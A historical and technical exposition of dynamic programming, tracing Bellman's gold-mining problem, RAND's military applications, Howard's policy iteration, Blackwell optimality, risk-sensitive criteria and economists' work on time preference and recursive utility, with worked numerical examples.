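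The printed version of the 1954 address has 1 − r and 1 − s in the denominators instead of 1 − p and 1 − q. This looks like Bellman's own mistake, because it also appears in the RAND typescript of *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954). In the example, the wrong denominators give A a score of about 34 and B a score of 72, so the owner would start with the wrong mine.

Bellman and Lehman show that the correct rule extends to any number of mines. If the number of operations is limited, the best choice can differ from the rule near the end, as it does when only one operation is left. When enough operations remain, the best choice matches the rule in every state. The proof relies heavily on each operation affecting only one mine. Samuel Karlin and Harold Shapiro found a more complicated process for which the rule fails, and Bellman warned his readers about it.

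### What the gold left out

Planners needed values for p, q, r and s to apply the rule to bombers, but only two atomic bombs had ever been used in war. RAND worked hard to estimate these values. Klein reports that by 1950 its staff had calculated expected outcomes for more than 400,000 bomber configurations, accounting for factors such as weather and enemy geography.

Deciding what to count as gold was harder. In Bellman's equation, a breakdown ends the process and loses only the gold that the machine would have mined later. A planner who applies this to a bomber counts the strikes the plane can no longer make but not the loss of the crew. The Air Force complained about this kind of omission, and about RAND's attempts to put a price on servicemen's lives. In 1951, the RAND researchers Jacob Marschak and M. R. Mickey considered treating expected deaths as a separate quantity alongside the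 budget and the probability of victory. They set the idea aside and considered only the probability of victory that a fixed budget could buy.

If each breakdown in the mining problem costs c, then c is subtracted from both indices when comparing A-then-B with B-then-A. The order of operations stays the same, but the owner should use the machine only while the larger index is above c. At a cost of 100 per breakdown, one operation in A is worthwhile because its index is 120. After that the indices are 84 and 90, so the owner should retire the machine. A planner who ignores the loss of the crew might therefore choose the right targets in the right order but send the bomber on too many missions.

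### Approximation in policy space

Bellman also noticed that, in the gold-mining problem, it was much easier to say what the owner should do than to give a formula for f, the expected yield. He says in his autobiography that he had never seen this before and that it intrigued him. Since f can be calculated from the optimal policy, and the best choice in any state can be read from f, a mathematician can look for whichever is easier to find.

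It also suited RAND's customer, the Air Force, which Klein argues cared more about how to maximise damage than about exactly how much damage the best plan would do.

The usual method for solving an equation like Bellman's was successive approximation. One guesses a function, puts it into the right-hand side, calculates the left-hand side, and repeats with the result. Bellman called this approximation in function space. In the alternative, approximation in policy space, one guesses a policy, calculates its value, and uses that as the first approximation to f.

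Suppose the owner of the two mines begins with the crude policy of always using A. Its value is 24 from the first operation plus 0.8 times the value of the same policy with 70 per cent as much gold, which comes to about 54.5. If the owner chooses the first operation freely and then returns to the crude policy, starting with A still gives 54.5, but starting with B gives 0.6 × (60 + 54.5), or about 68.7. If the owner chooses the first two operations freely, the best plan is A, then B, then A for ever, which is worth about 71.1. The optimal policy is worth about 75.1, so two rounds are enough to close most of the gap and identify the right first move.

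The figures never go down, because keeping the previous plan is always one of the options. Each figure is also the value of a plan the owner could carry out. A planner who runs out of time or money for computing can therefore stop after any round and use the latest plan, which is at least as good as the first guess. This is not guaranteed when the planner starts from an arbitrary guess at f.

Another advantage, in Bellman's view, was that experience is a better guide to policies than to values. A manager may not know what a process is worth under the best policy but still have a sensible rule of thumb for running it. For the investment problem, Bellman suggested starting with the policy of putting all the money into whichever use promised the better return for its cost, and then improving that policy.

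The emphasis on policies also changed how he approached problems in continuous time. Mathematicians had long used the calculus of variations to find the best path from a given starting point, which amounts to a schedule of what to do at each moment. Bellman looked instead for the best action as a function of the current state and the time left. Suppose that the state x changes at a rate G(x, v) when the decision-maker takes action v, which earns F(x, v) per unit of time. Let f(x, T) be the highest possible total when T units of time remain. Over a very short interval the decision-maker collects a little of F, while the state moves a little and the time left shrinks. The recursion then becomes

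∂f/∂T = max_v [ F(x, v) + G(x, v) ∂f/∂x ]

The left side is the value of having slightly more time. The right side contains the current rate of earning and the rate at which the action raises or lowers future earnings by changing the state. If the reward also depends on the date, as it does in Samuelson's discounted integral, one can include the date in the state. The solution is a rule that still works if something knocks the system off its planned path, so engineers could use it for feedback control.

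### Why a running total was convenient

Bellman thought that a theory meant for practical use "stands or falls" on its ability to produce numbers, which were hard to compute in the early 1950s. RAND's own computer, the JOHNNIAC, did not begin operating until 1953. The recursion avoids listing every sequence of decisions, but it still requires a value for each state, and each additional quantity the decision-maker has to track multiplies the number of states.

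In the investment problem, Bellman lists three such quantities: the money available, the number of stages left and the return collected so far. If the money and the return can each take 100 values and there are 20 stages, a full table has 200,000 entries. But an investor who maximises the expected total can ignore the return so far, because it adds the same amount to the result of every option. This reduces the table to 2,000 entries. If the process is long enough to treat as endless, the investor can also ignore the number of stages left, which reduces the table to 100 entries.

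Bellman openly gives ease of calculation as a reason for choosing an objective. He writes that criteria that reduce the number of state variables are of particular importance, and that expected return is "perhaps the most important". Maximizing expected return can mean counting the tenth destroyed factory as much as the first, and ease of calculation is no reason to believe that a commander values them equally.

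Other objectives require the decision-maker to remember past returns. For example, suppose two mine owners each need 110 units of gold to pay a debt and care about nothing else. Each has 70 units left in A, 60 in B and time for one more operation. The owner who has already mined 90 needs 20 more and should use A, which yields 21 with probability 0.8. The owner who has mined 80 needs 30 more, which only B can provide. The best choice differs even though the mines and the machine are the same, so the state has to include the gold already mined.

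Bellman and Lehman investigated which objectives avoid this requirement. They replaced the amount of gold z with a utility φ(z) and asked when the best choice would depend only on the gold still in the ground, whatever the probabilities and fractions. Among continuous functions, they found only two families. Linear functions give the same decisions as expected gold. Exponential functions, φ(z) = e^(bz) with b above 0, describe an owner who likes risk. The exponential form works because e^(b(a+z)) equals e^(ba) × e^(bz), so the amount a already mined multiplies the value of every option by the same factor.

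The exponential owner follows the original rule with rx replaced by e^(brx) − 1 and sy by e^(bsy) − 1. For b = 0.02, the indices in the example are about 3.3 for A and 3.5 for B, so this owner should start with B, while an owner who maximises expected gold should start with A.

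## Markov decision processes and the choice between criteria, 1953 to 1974

In Bellman's gold-mining problem, the machine eventually breaks down and the process ends. A factory or a mail-order business has no natural last step, so its total reward over an endless run can be infinite. Between 1953 and 1974, mathematicians worked out several ways to rank policies for such processes, and these often but not always give the same ranking.

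### A game that can end after any move

One way to keep the total finite is to give every step some chance of being the last. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, did this for two players who move among a finite number of positions. In each position, both players choose an action at the same time. These actions determine how much one player pays the other, how likely each position is to come next, and how likely the game is to end, a probability that is always above zero. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe this as the first general dynamic model of a game.

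Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, restates the argument in modern terms. If no payment is larger than M and the game always ends with probability at least s, the expected total cannot exceed

M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s

With payments of up to 10 and at least a one-in-ten chance of ending, the limit is 100.

Let v(k) be the value of position k, the expected total that the first player can guarantee from there. Adding the expected value of the next position to each payment in k gives the payoff table of a one-round game, and v(k) must equal the value of that game. Shapley showed that these equations have exactly one solution. Repeated substitution converges to it from any initial guess, because each substitution multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − s. Each player also has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current position, although it may require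 random moves so that the opponent cannot predict them.

If the second player never has a choice, the value of each table is its largest entry, and Shapley's equations become a Bellman equation. If the game also ends with the same probability s after every move, 1 − s acts as the discount factor. Shapley's model is more general because the chance of ending can depend on the moves, as when an engineer runs a boiler at a pressure that may destroy it. A model with a constant discount factor would need a separate state for the destroyed boiler.

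### Cost per item

Bellman's 1957 paper on the machine with several sources of failure has neither a stopping probability nor a discount factor. The owner wants the lowest expected cost per item in the long run. Bellman starts with the total for a fixed number of steps, N. In terms of rewards, let b_i(q) be the immediate reward for decision q in state i, and a_ij(q) the probability that it leads to state j. The best expected total is then

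f_N(i) = max_q [ b_i(q) + Σⱼ a_ij(q) f_{N−1}(j) ]

This total may grow without limit, but Bellman proves that it grows at a steady rate. However large N becomes, f_N(i) stays within a fixed distance of N × r, where r is the highest long-run average reward per step. The rate r is the same from every starting state, and it satisfies

r + x_i = max_q [ b_i(q) + Σⱼ a_ij(q) x_j ]

The numbers x_i measure how much better it is to start in one state than in another. For the two-state machine described earlier, r is 3 and a good machine is worth 7 more than a worn one. The best totals from a worn machine over one to six steps are 2, 6, 8, 12, 14 and 18, so every two steps add 6.

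Bellman assumed that every decision gives at least some minimum probability of moving from any state to any other in one step. The two-state machine violates this assumption because a good machine never stays good, but the result still holds for it. Bellman explained that the essential requirement is that the states form one interlinked system. If a firm has two unconnected factories, one earning 3 a step and the other 5, the average earnings per step depend on where the process starts.

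### The Sears catalogues

Ronald Howard met the same kind of problem while consulting for the retailer Sears, Roebuck, which had to choose the customers who would receive its catalogues. In a recollection first published in 1978, he says the model had about 50 states and transitions occurred once a season. The reward was the marginal profit from a transition minus the cost of the catalogues. Howard's team estimated the transition probabilities with special runs of Sears's Addressograph system, which held customer records on metal plates.

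The best policy differed from the one Sears had been using. It also differed from the policy with the highest immediate profit, because it took account of how a mailing would affect the customer's later states. The model predicted that profits from the catalogue business would rise by a few per cent, or several million dollars a year. Sears tested the policy on a group of customers whose purchases it monitored closely, and later used it for all of them. Howard says the results closely matched the predictions.

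Howard solved the problem for both discounted and average reward. He used *value iteration*, the method of successive approximation that Bellman called approximation in function space. This was slow on vacuum-tube computers, and Howard suspected that he could find the best policy more directly. After about six months he had developed *policy iteration*, which he published in a 1960 book. The book used artificial examples because the Sears work was confidential. In 1978 Howard knew of only one other significant application of MDPs, in metals futures, which was also confidential.

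### Policy iteration

With discounting, the method has four steps:

1. Choose any policy that assigns one action to each state.
2. Calculate its exact value in every state by solving the linear equations for Vπ.
3. In each state, use these values to find the action with the highest immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Keep the old action if no other is better.
4. If no action has changed, stop. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the new policy.

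Suppose the owner of the two-state machine starts with the policy of always running it, with γ = 0.9. A worn machine is then worth 20 and a good one 28. Repairing the worn machine once and then returning to the old policy is worth −4 + 0.9 × 28 = 21.2, which is more than 20, so the owner switches to repairing. The new policy has the values found earlier, about 26.3 and 33.7. These satisfy the Bellman equation with the maximum, so the method stops.

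The switch looked as if it would gain 1.2, but it actually gained about 6.3. This is because the owner collects the 1.2 every time the machine is worn, which happens now, in two steps, in four steps and so on:

1.2 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 1.2 / 0.19 ≈ 6.3

The same calculation works for any MDP. To find the gain from a new policy, multiply the advantage of its action in each state by the discounted number of visits to that state, then add up the results. Policy iteration never picks an action with a negative advantage, and the number of visits cannot be negative, so a round of policy iteration cannot lower the value of any state.

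Policy iteration stops when no change of action in a single state improves the policy. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, prove that no other policy is then better. A model with 50 states and two actions in each has about 10¹⁵ policies, but policy iteration must eventually stop because it never returns to a policy it has rejected. In practice it usually needs only a few rounds.

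In each round of Bellman's approximation in policy space, the decision-maker can make one more decision freely before returning to the original policy. Howard instead evaluates the improved policy as if the decision-maker will follow it forever. He said he had not known of Bellman's version, although his adviser might have.

For average reward, step 2 uses the equations with r and x_i, without the maximum. If x is set to zero for the worn state, always running the machine gives r = 2 and makes a good machine worth 8 more than a worn one. Repairing a worn machine then scores −4 + 8 = 4, against 2 for running it, so the owner switches to repairing. Evaluating this new policy gives r = 3 and a difference of 7, and no further change helps.

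### Four ways to rank the same policies

By 1960, people who used the model could choose among three criteria:

- *Total reward* is the expected sum of all rewards. It works for a fixed number of steps, or for a process like Shapley's that is certain to end.
- *Discounted reward* is the expected discounted sum.
- *Average reward* is the expected total over N steps divided by N, as N goes to infinity.

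For the machine, total reward over an endless run is no help, because both policies earn an infinite amount. The answer from discounted reward depends on γ. Starting with a worn machine, repairing is worth (10γ − 4)/(1 − γ²) and running is worth 2/(1 − γ), so the difference is

(8γ − 6)/(1 − γ²)

This is positive only above the threshold of 0.75 given earlier. Average reward also favours repairing, by 3 to 2.

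Average reward needs no discount factor, but it is unaffected by the rewards in any finite period. If two dealers sell identical machines for 50 and 500, the owner's long-run average is 3 per step with either purchase, so the average gives no reason to prefer the cheaper dealer.

Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, treated the undiscounted problem as the limit of discounted problems. A policy is now called *Blackwell optimal* if it is best for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. For the machine, the Blackwell optimal policy is to repair it and to buy from the cheaper dealer, whose 450 saving counts in full at every discount factor.

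Blackwell proved that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. The values of a fixed policy solve a set of linear equations, so each is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two different functions of this kind can be equal at only finitely many points, as the machine's two policies are at γ = 0.75. There are also only finitely many fixed policies, so their order stops changing after the last point where any two of them cross, and whichever is best there stays best up to 1.

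In finite MDPs, a Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest average reward. Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, proves the stronger result that the policy's expected total reward over any number of steps is within a fixed amount of the best possible. An owner who keeps repairing the machine loses at most 6 compared with someone who knows when the factory will close. The loss occurs when the last action before closing is a repair.

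Arthur Veinott defined a series of criteria between average and Blackwell optimality in 1969. If the discount factor is 1/(1 + ρ), with a small interest rate ρ, the value of a policy is

g/ρ + h + further terms that vanish as ρ goes to 0

where g is the average reward. Veinott's criteria compare g first, then h among policies with the same g, and so on. The two dealers tie on g and differ by 450 on h. A policy that passes every comparison in the series is Blackwell optimal.

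### How close to 1 is close enough?

Blackwell's theorem suggests solving the discounted problem with a discount factor γ very close to 1, but it is difficult to know how close γ must be. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) shows that no single value works for every MDP. In its example, a decision-maker can do nothing or pay 1 now to receive a small income ε at every later step. Paying is Blackwell optimal, but it is worthwhile only if γ is above 1/(1 + ε). This threshold is about 0.990 when ε = 0.01 and approaches 1 as ε shrinks.

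Grand-Clément and Petrik also showed that, contrary to a common assumption, solving a problem at a discount factor for which a Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal may not produce a Blackwell-optimal policy. In one of their examples, such a policy is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards, but at exactly 3/4 another policy ties with it. A computer solving the problem at 3/4 could return the other policy, which is not Blackwell optimal. They therefore define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the lowest value above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal.

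They derived an upper limit on this number from the number of states and the precision of the rewards and probabilities. For the two-state machine, their formula gives a discount factor within 10⁻¹⁶ of 1, although anything above 0.75 would work. The number of digits in the discount factor grows slowly enough with the size of the problem that linear programming remains practical in theory.

Later work tightened the limit. For processes without chance, *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) reduced the number of decimal places by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of states. The 2026 bound from Allamigeon and colleagues gives about 0.992 for the machine. They compared only policies that differ in one state, which gave them simpler polynomials to bound.

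Some processes require a discount factor extremely close to 1, so better mathematics cannot remove the problem altogether. In one that Allamigeon and colleagues construct, a player can do nothing or pay for an attempt at a permanent income. With ten states, for example, each attempt might cost 1 and succeed only if nine steps in a row go well, each with a one-in-ten chance, and success might bring 1 per step forever. The player will then pay a billion times on average before succeeding. Paying is still the best policy by both Blackwell's criterion and average reward, but a player who discounts should pay only if the interest rate is below about one billionth per step. Both criteria assume unlimited patience, which is a good reason not to treat either as a neutral choice for someone who has no discount factor in mind.

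### When there are infinitely many states

Blackwell's proof needs a finite model. Flynn (1974), in *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming*, kept the number of actions finite and the rewards bounded but allowed a countably infinite set of states. He gave an example in which a policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1 but does not have the best average cost. He also gave conditions that rule this out.

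The choice between two income streams can depend on the criterion. Suppose one stream pays 0.4 at every step, and the other pays 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four steps, 0 for eight steps and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. The running average of the second stream never converges, because it falls to 1/3 at the end of every block of zeros and rises to about 2/3 at the end of every block of ones. Discounting smooths out these swings, and for γ near 1 the second stream is worth about as much as a steady 0.5, so it is Blackwell optimal. But someone who judges a stream by the lowest level to which its average keeps returning will prefer the steady 0.4.

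Generating the second stream takes infinitely many states, because the process must track its position in ever longer blocks. In a finite MDP, the expected running average of reward under a fixed policy converges.

Even with finitely many states, a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist if the transition probabilities are uncertain. In a *robust* MDP, the decision-maker knows only a set of possible probabilities and judges each policy by the worst of them. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that Blackwell's reasoning still applies to some common sets with finitely many corners. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) gives an example with another kind of set where the values of two policies cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1, so neither stays best and no Blackwell-optimal policy exists.

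### An exponential score for risk

All of these criteria take an expectation of rewards, and so are neutral about risk. In 1972 Howard and James Matheson changed this part of the objective. They scored a whole run by an exponential function of its total reward, S. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, write the criterion as a logarithm, which converts the score back into units of reward:

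(1/θ) ln E[ e^(θS) ]

A negative θ makes the decision-maker averse to risk, a positive θ makes them seek it, and as θ approaches 0 the criterion approaches the ordinary expected total. Bellman and Lehman had found that exponential utility let the mine owner ignore the gold already mined. The same property gives a recursion here. With N steps left and no discounting,

V_N(s) = maxₐ (1/θ) ln Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) e^(θ[R(s, a, s′) + V_{N−1}(s′)])

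Suppose again that each repair of the machine costs either nothing or 8, with equal chances. For an owner with θ = −0.1, this gamble is as bad as a sure cost of about 4.8. Repairing is worth (10 − 4.8)/2, or 2.6 per step, which is still more than the 2 from running it. For θ = −0.5, the equivalent cost is about 6.7 and repairing is worth less than 1.7 per step, so the owner leaves the machine worn.

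The recursion works only because this owner's attitude to risk does not depend on past earnings. The owner must treat the next repair the same way whether they have made a fortune from the machine or are nearly bankrupt.

Discounting complicates the exponential criterion. Discounted rewards shrink with time, so the gambles they involve matter less, and the recursion has to multiply θ by γ at every step. The owner gradually becomes almost risk-neutral. Pitera and Stettner explain that the best action in a given state may then depend on the date.

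With θ = −0.5 and γ = 0.9, the owner leaves the machine worn for at least the first ten steps and later starts repairing it, although the machine, the costs and the probabilities have not changed. With γ = 0.99, the owner waits more than 50 steps. The owner's eventual policy can therefore be wrong for the undiscounted problem, where θ stays at −0.5 and the best policy is never to repair. Pitera and Stettner show that Blackwell's link between the two problems holds in a weaker form for processes in which every state can lead to every other. For any chosen step, if γ is close enough to 1, the rule the owner follows at that step would be optimal for the undiscounted average if used for ever.

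## Which preferences dynamic programming can serve, 1955 to 1978

Bellman and Howard started from objectives that suited the recursion. Other researchers started from preferences and asked which of them would let a decision-maker find the best policy by working backwards. Economists asked what conditions preferences must meet for a discounted sum to represent them, and operations researchers asked which objectives other than sums dynamic programming could handle.

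### Plans that the planner abandons

The person in the earlier example counts today's satisfaction in full and all later satisfaction at half, so they take 10 today over 15 tomorrow. If both rewards are a year further away, they plan to wait for the 15, but when the year is up they take the 10.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, pointed out that such a reversal can occur without any surprise or unexpected change of taste, because the weights depend on distance from the present, which changes as time passes. Weights attached to calendar dates do not cause such reversals. For example, someone who looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday has the same reason to do so whether it is January or August.

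Samuelson had noticed that a constant discount rate keeps a person to the plan. Strotz showed that, among weights based on distance, nothing else does. Let λ(t) be the weight on a reward t steps away, with λ(0) = 1. A plan survives reconsideration only if the relative weight of any two future dates stays the same as they approach. The ratio λ(t + 1)/λ(t) must therefore be the same for every t, which gives

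λ(t) = γᵗ

The weights in the example are 1, ½, ½, ½ and so on, so the ratio of each weight to the one before it is ½ for the first step and 1 for every later step.

Suppose the same person can take 10 today, 16 tomorrow or 24 the day after, but only one of them. Today these count as 10, 8 and 12, so the best plan is to wait for the 24. Tomorrow the 16 will count in full and the 24 as 12, so the person will take the 16. Someone who does not foresee this passes up the 10 and ends up with the 16, which today counts as only 8.

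Strotz described two strategies for people who do foresee it. *Precommitment* means removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it. Here, that is worth up to 2 today, the difference between 12 and 10. (Strotz took his annual salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although the earlier money would have earned interest.) *Consistent planning* means choosing the best plan among those one will actually carry out, here taking the 10. A consistent planner can still work backwards, but has to predict tomorrow's choice with tomorrow's weights and then value the result with today's, whereas Bellman's equation uses one value function for both steps.

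Strotz thought that people do not bind themselves more often because uncertainty makes it valuable to keep their options open. He also supposed that most people are born with weights that favour the immediate present, and that they learn from their upbringing to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate. His evidence was casual, and included sellers who asked for no payment for two months and an army that offered recruits leave as soon as they enlisted.

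Strotz found the prescriptive question harder. If a person's preferences differ from one date to the next, respecting that person's wishes means choosing which date's wishes to follow. Strotz compared the problem to weighing the interests of different people. He tentatively suggested trusting people to divide resources between future dates, provided that none of those dates was close.

### What Koopmans had to assume

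Strotz had assumed a weighted sum from the start. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, assumed only a utility function that ranks whole programmes of consumption over an endless future, and imposed conditions on the ranking. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists five:

- *Continuity*: a small change in a programme never makes its utility jump.
- *Sensitivity*: some change in the first period alone alters the utility of a programme. This excludes someone who cares only about the distant future.
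- *Independence*: the ranking of first-period consumption does not depend on what follows, and the ranking of what follows does not depend on first-period consumption.
- *Stationarity*: if two programmes begin with the same consumption, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier leaves their order unchanged.
- *Boundedness*: there is a best programme and a worst one.

Independence lets one number summarise the first period and another summarise everything after it. Stationarity ensures that the person ranks the later programme by the same function as the whole. Together they give a recursion,

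U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = V(u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, …))

where u is the satisfaction from one period's consumption and V increases in both of its arguments. This is more general than a discounted sum. V might, for instance, discount the future more heavily when present consumption is high.

To get the sum, Koopmans needed a stronger kind of independence. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, express it as a condition on the first two periods: trade-offs between today and tomorrow must not depend on consumption after that. Someone who would give up a good dinner today for a better one tomorrow must be willing to do so whatever is on the menu the day after. Stationarity extends the condition to every later pair of neighbouring periods, and the utility of a programme can then take the form

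u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + u₃(x₃) + …

Stationarity requires the functions u₂, u₃, … to rank programmes exactly as u₁, u₂, … do, so each function is a fixed multiple γ of the one before, plus a constant that does not affect the ranking. The other conditions imply that γ is less than 1.

This result was striking because Koopmans had not assumed impatience. In a later paper in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he told planners that no utility function over all consumption paths can treat every date alike and also satisfy the other postulates. If all periods have equal weight, a gain of 1 in every later period outweighs any finite loss in the first. At γ = 0.9, those gains are worth only 9, but a harm 100 periods away counts for about 1/38,000 of the same harm today. HET Website presents this as an ethical dilemma, since a planner must either let endless future gains outweigh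 any loss to one generation or give later generations less weight.

The person who halves delayed rewards satisfies independence but violates stationarity, because adding an identical day before both options reverses the person's preference between them. The champagne drinker never abandons a plan but also violates stationarity, because moving the bottle a day earlier moves it away from the birthday. Stationarity is therefore stronger than consistency, since it also requires that the date make no difference.

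Bleichrodt and colleagues found technical faults in Koopmans's work. He never specified which programmes the person had to rank, and ranking all of them requires bounded utility. If γ is 0.9 and satisfaction grows by 20 per cent a period, each term of the sum is 1.08 times the last and the total is infinite. They repaired the theorem by admitting only programmes in which the sufficiently distant future hardly affects the ranking. They regard stationarity as the theorem's most critical empirical condition. Observed violations of stationarity encouraged economists to use other models, including a 1968 model by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak that includes the halving person as a simple case.

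### Beyond sums

Operations researchers worked from the objective's formula. In *Composition Principles for Synthesis of Optimal Multistage Processes* (1964), L. G. Mitten, an industrial engineer at Northwestern University, gave conditions under which optimal parts can be combined into an optimal process. The conditions apply to the function that combines the parts' returns. The usual statement has two conditions, which Furukawa and Iwamoto (1976), in *Dynamic Programming on Recursive Reward Systems*, credit to George Nemhauser.

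*Separability* means that a single number can summarise everything after the first step. If G is the return of a whole run,

G(s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …) = g(s₁, a₁, G(s₂, a₂, …))

*Monotonicity* means that a higher later return never lowers the total: if c is at most d, then g(s, a, c) is at most g(s, a, d). When both hold and nothing is random, improving the rest of a policy cannot make the whole worse, so

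f(s) = maxₐ g(s, a, f(s′))

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. Denardo (1966), in *Elements of sequential decision processes*, a RAND memorandum, proved that for every problem of this kind some policy is optimal from all states at once.

A sum satisfies both conditions, and so does the minimum, which suits a system that is only as strong as its weakest part. A product satisfies them if no factor is negative. To see how a negative factor causes trouble, suppose the first choice multiplies the result by 1 or −1, and the second choice is between 3 and −5. Someone working backwards keeps the 3 because it is larger and ends with 3, but choosing −1 and then −5 would give 5.

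When the objective is the minimum, the recursion can work even though Bellman's principle of optimality fails. Suppose the first step brings 2 whatever happens, and the second offers 5 or 3. The minimum is 2 either way, so a policy that takes the 3 is optimal overall even though its second half is not. The recursion still finds an optimal policy, the one that takes the 5. Furukawa and Iwamoto show that the full principle holds if a higher later return always raises the total. *Representation of discrete optimization problems by discrete dynamic programs* shows that this strict condition characterises the problems in which the recursion can find every optimal solution. If a higher later return merely never lowers the total, the recursion may find only some of them.

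The requirements are stricter when outcomes are random. The recursion averages later returns before combining them with the present reward, so the average of g has to equal g of the average. This holds when g is linear in the later return, as a sum is, but not when g is the maximum. If a reward of 5 is followed by an even chance of 10 or nothing, the expected maximum is 7.5, but the larger of 5 and the average later reward is 5. Furukawa and Iwamoto therefore include the maximum and minimum only among the deterministic cases.

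### Rankings in place of numbers

Ten years after his first paper, Mitten replaced the real-valued objective with preference relations in *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* (1974) and gave conditions under which the recursion still finds an optimal sequence of decisions. He assumed a set of preferences between "intermediate policies" for each state, according to *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023), which extends his approach to problems without a reward function.

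The essential condition is an ordinal form of monotonicity. If the decision-maker likes continuation p at least as much as continuation q from some state, any action leading to that state must be at least as good when followed by p as when followed by q. One can then work backwards, storing the best continuation from each state instead of its value.

Suppose a convoy commander wants to lose as few ships as possible and considers cost only to break ties. From a certain port, one route loses 1 ship and costs 90, and another loses 2 ships and costs 20, so the commander prefers the first. An earlier leg that loses 1 ship and costs 30 raises the totals to 2 ships and 120 for the first route and 3 ships and 50 for the second, and the commander still prefers the first. This ranking does not require a price per ship. If costs have a known upper limit, though, a large enough price per ship gives the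 same ranking, so this example does not strictly need the ordinal method.

In 1975 Matthew Sobel extended the ordinal approach to infinite-horizon processes, both deterministic and stochastic. He showed that if an optimal policy exists, there is also an optimal *stationary* policy, which applies the same rule at every step. A form of policy improvement still works, so comparisons can replace Howard's numerical values.

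An ordinal procedure can easily fail to meet the conditions. *Analysis of a Preference Order Assembly Line Problem* (Sniedovich, 1981) examined a published method for dividing work along an assembly line when task times are uncertain. In general the method violated monotonicity, so its solutions were not guaranteed to be optimal. For a class of problems where it did work, Sniedovich could rewrite it as an ordinary dynamic programme with a numerical objective.

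### Putting the past into the state

Some reasonable aims fail the conditions. Suppose a player wants to maximise the chance of collecting at least 10, and the last choice is between a sure 5 and an even chance of 10 or nothing. The best choice depends on what the player already has, as it did for the mine owners who had a debt to pay. A player with 5 should take the sure 5, while a player with nothing should gamble.

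Separability fails here. Suppose the rewards still to come are either a sure 5 or a sure 0. Judged only by their own chance of reaching 10, both score zero. But after an initial reward of 5, the sure 5 reaches the target and the sure 0 does not. A formula that uses only the first reward and the score of the rest therefore cannot distinguish them.

The remedy is *state augmentation*, which adds a record of the past to the state. Bellman had done this with the return collected so far. If y is the running total and N steps remain, let W_N(s, y) be the best chance of finishing with at least 10. Then

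W_N(s, y) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) W_{N−1}(s′, y + R(s, a, s′))

with W₀(s, y) equal to 1 if y is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. This is an ordinary expected sum again, with a single reward of 1 at the end of a successful run.

Suppose the player must first choose between a sure 4 and an even chance of 5 or nothing. W₁ is 0.5 for a total of 0 or 4, and 1 for a total of 5. Taking the 4 therefore gives a 0.5 chance of success. The gamble gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the player should gamble, although the gamble's average reward is 2.5, less than the sure 4.

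This requires a larger table. With whole-number rewards that are never negative, the player has to distinguish totals from 0 to 9 and "10 or more", which multiplies the number of states by 11. If the rewards are in cents and the target is 10 dollars, the multiplier is 1,001. *State variables* describes the state as information, which can be complicated, and warns against thinking of it as a node in a network or the position on a game board. In the extreme case, the state is the entire history. Iwamoto treats objectives that depend on the total history and are neither separable nor monotonic, but the number of possible histories multiplies with every step.

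For a process of fixed length, the recursion can maximise the average of any score assigned to complete runs if the state is large enough. A larger state does not help the person who halves delayed rewards. With the date added to the state, the recursion can find the plan that is best by Monday's weights, but on Tuesday the person will want to maximise something else.

### Caring about when uncertainty ends

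Averaging a score over complete runs also rules out preferences about when uncertainty ends, because it treats two prospects as equal if they give the same payoffs with the same probabilities. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) ask readers to imagine that their consumption for the rest of their lives is already fixed but unknown to them, and to consider whether they would pay to learn it now. The information has no practical use, since there is nothing left to plan. Someone who would pay to know, or pay not to know, cares about when the uncertainty ends for its own sake.

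Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for such preferences and showed that no single utility function on lists of payoffs can represent them. The axioms weaken von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. As Klibanoff and Ozdenoren, in *Subjective Recursive Expected Utility*, explain, independence now applies only to risks that resolve at the same time. The resulting value at step t has the form

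Vₜ = U(cₜ, E[Vₜ₊₁])

where cₜ is current consumption and U increases in both arguments.

The shape of U in its second argument, v, determines whether the person prefers uncertainty to be resolved early or late. Suppose that cₜ is 0 and a coin toss decides whether next year's value is 1 or 0. If the toss happens today, today's value is the average of U(0, 1) and U(0, 0). If it happens next year, today's value is U(0, 0.5). With U = c + v², the early toss gives 0.5 and the late toss 0.25, so the person prefers the early toss. With U = c + √v, the values are 0.5 and about 0.71, so the person prefers to wait. If U is linear in v, timing makes no difference and the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility.

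Dynamic programming still works for these preferences. *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) proves that the value functions for decision problems of fixed length follow a recursion built from the same functions as the preferences. Because U increases in its second argument, a better continuation always improves the whole. The criterion need not be the average of any score for the run, so the formula no longer has to be linear in the later return.

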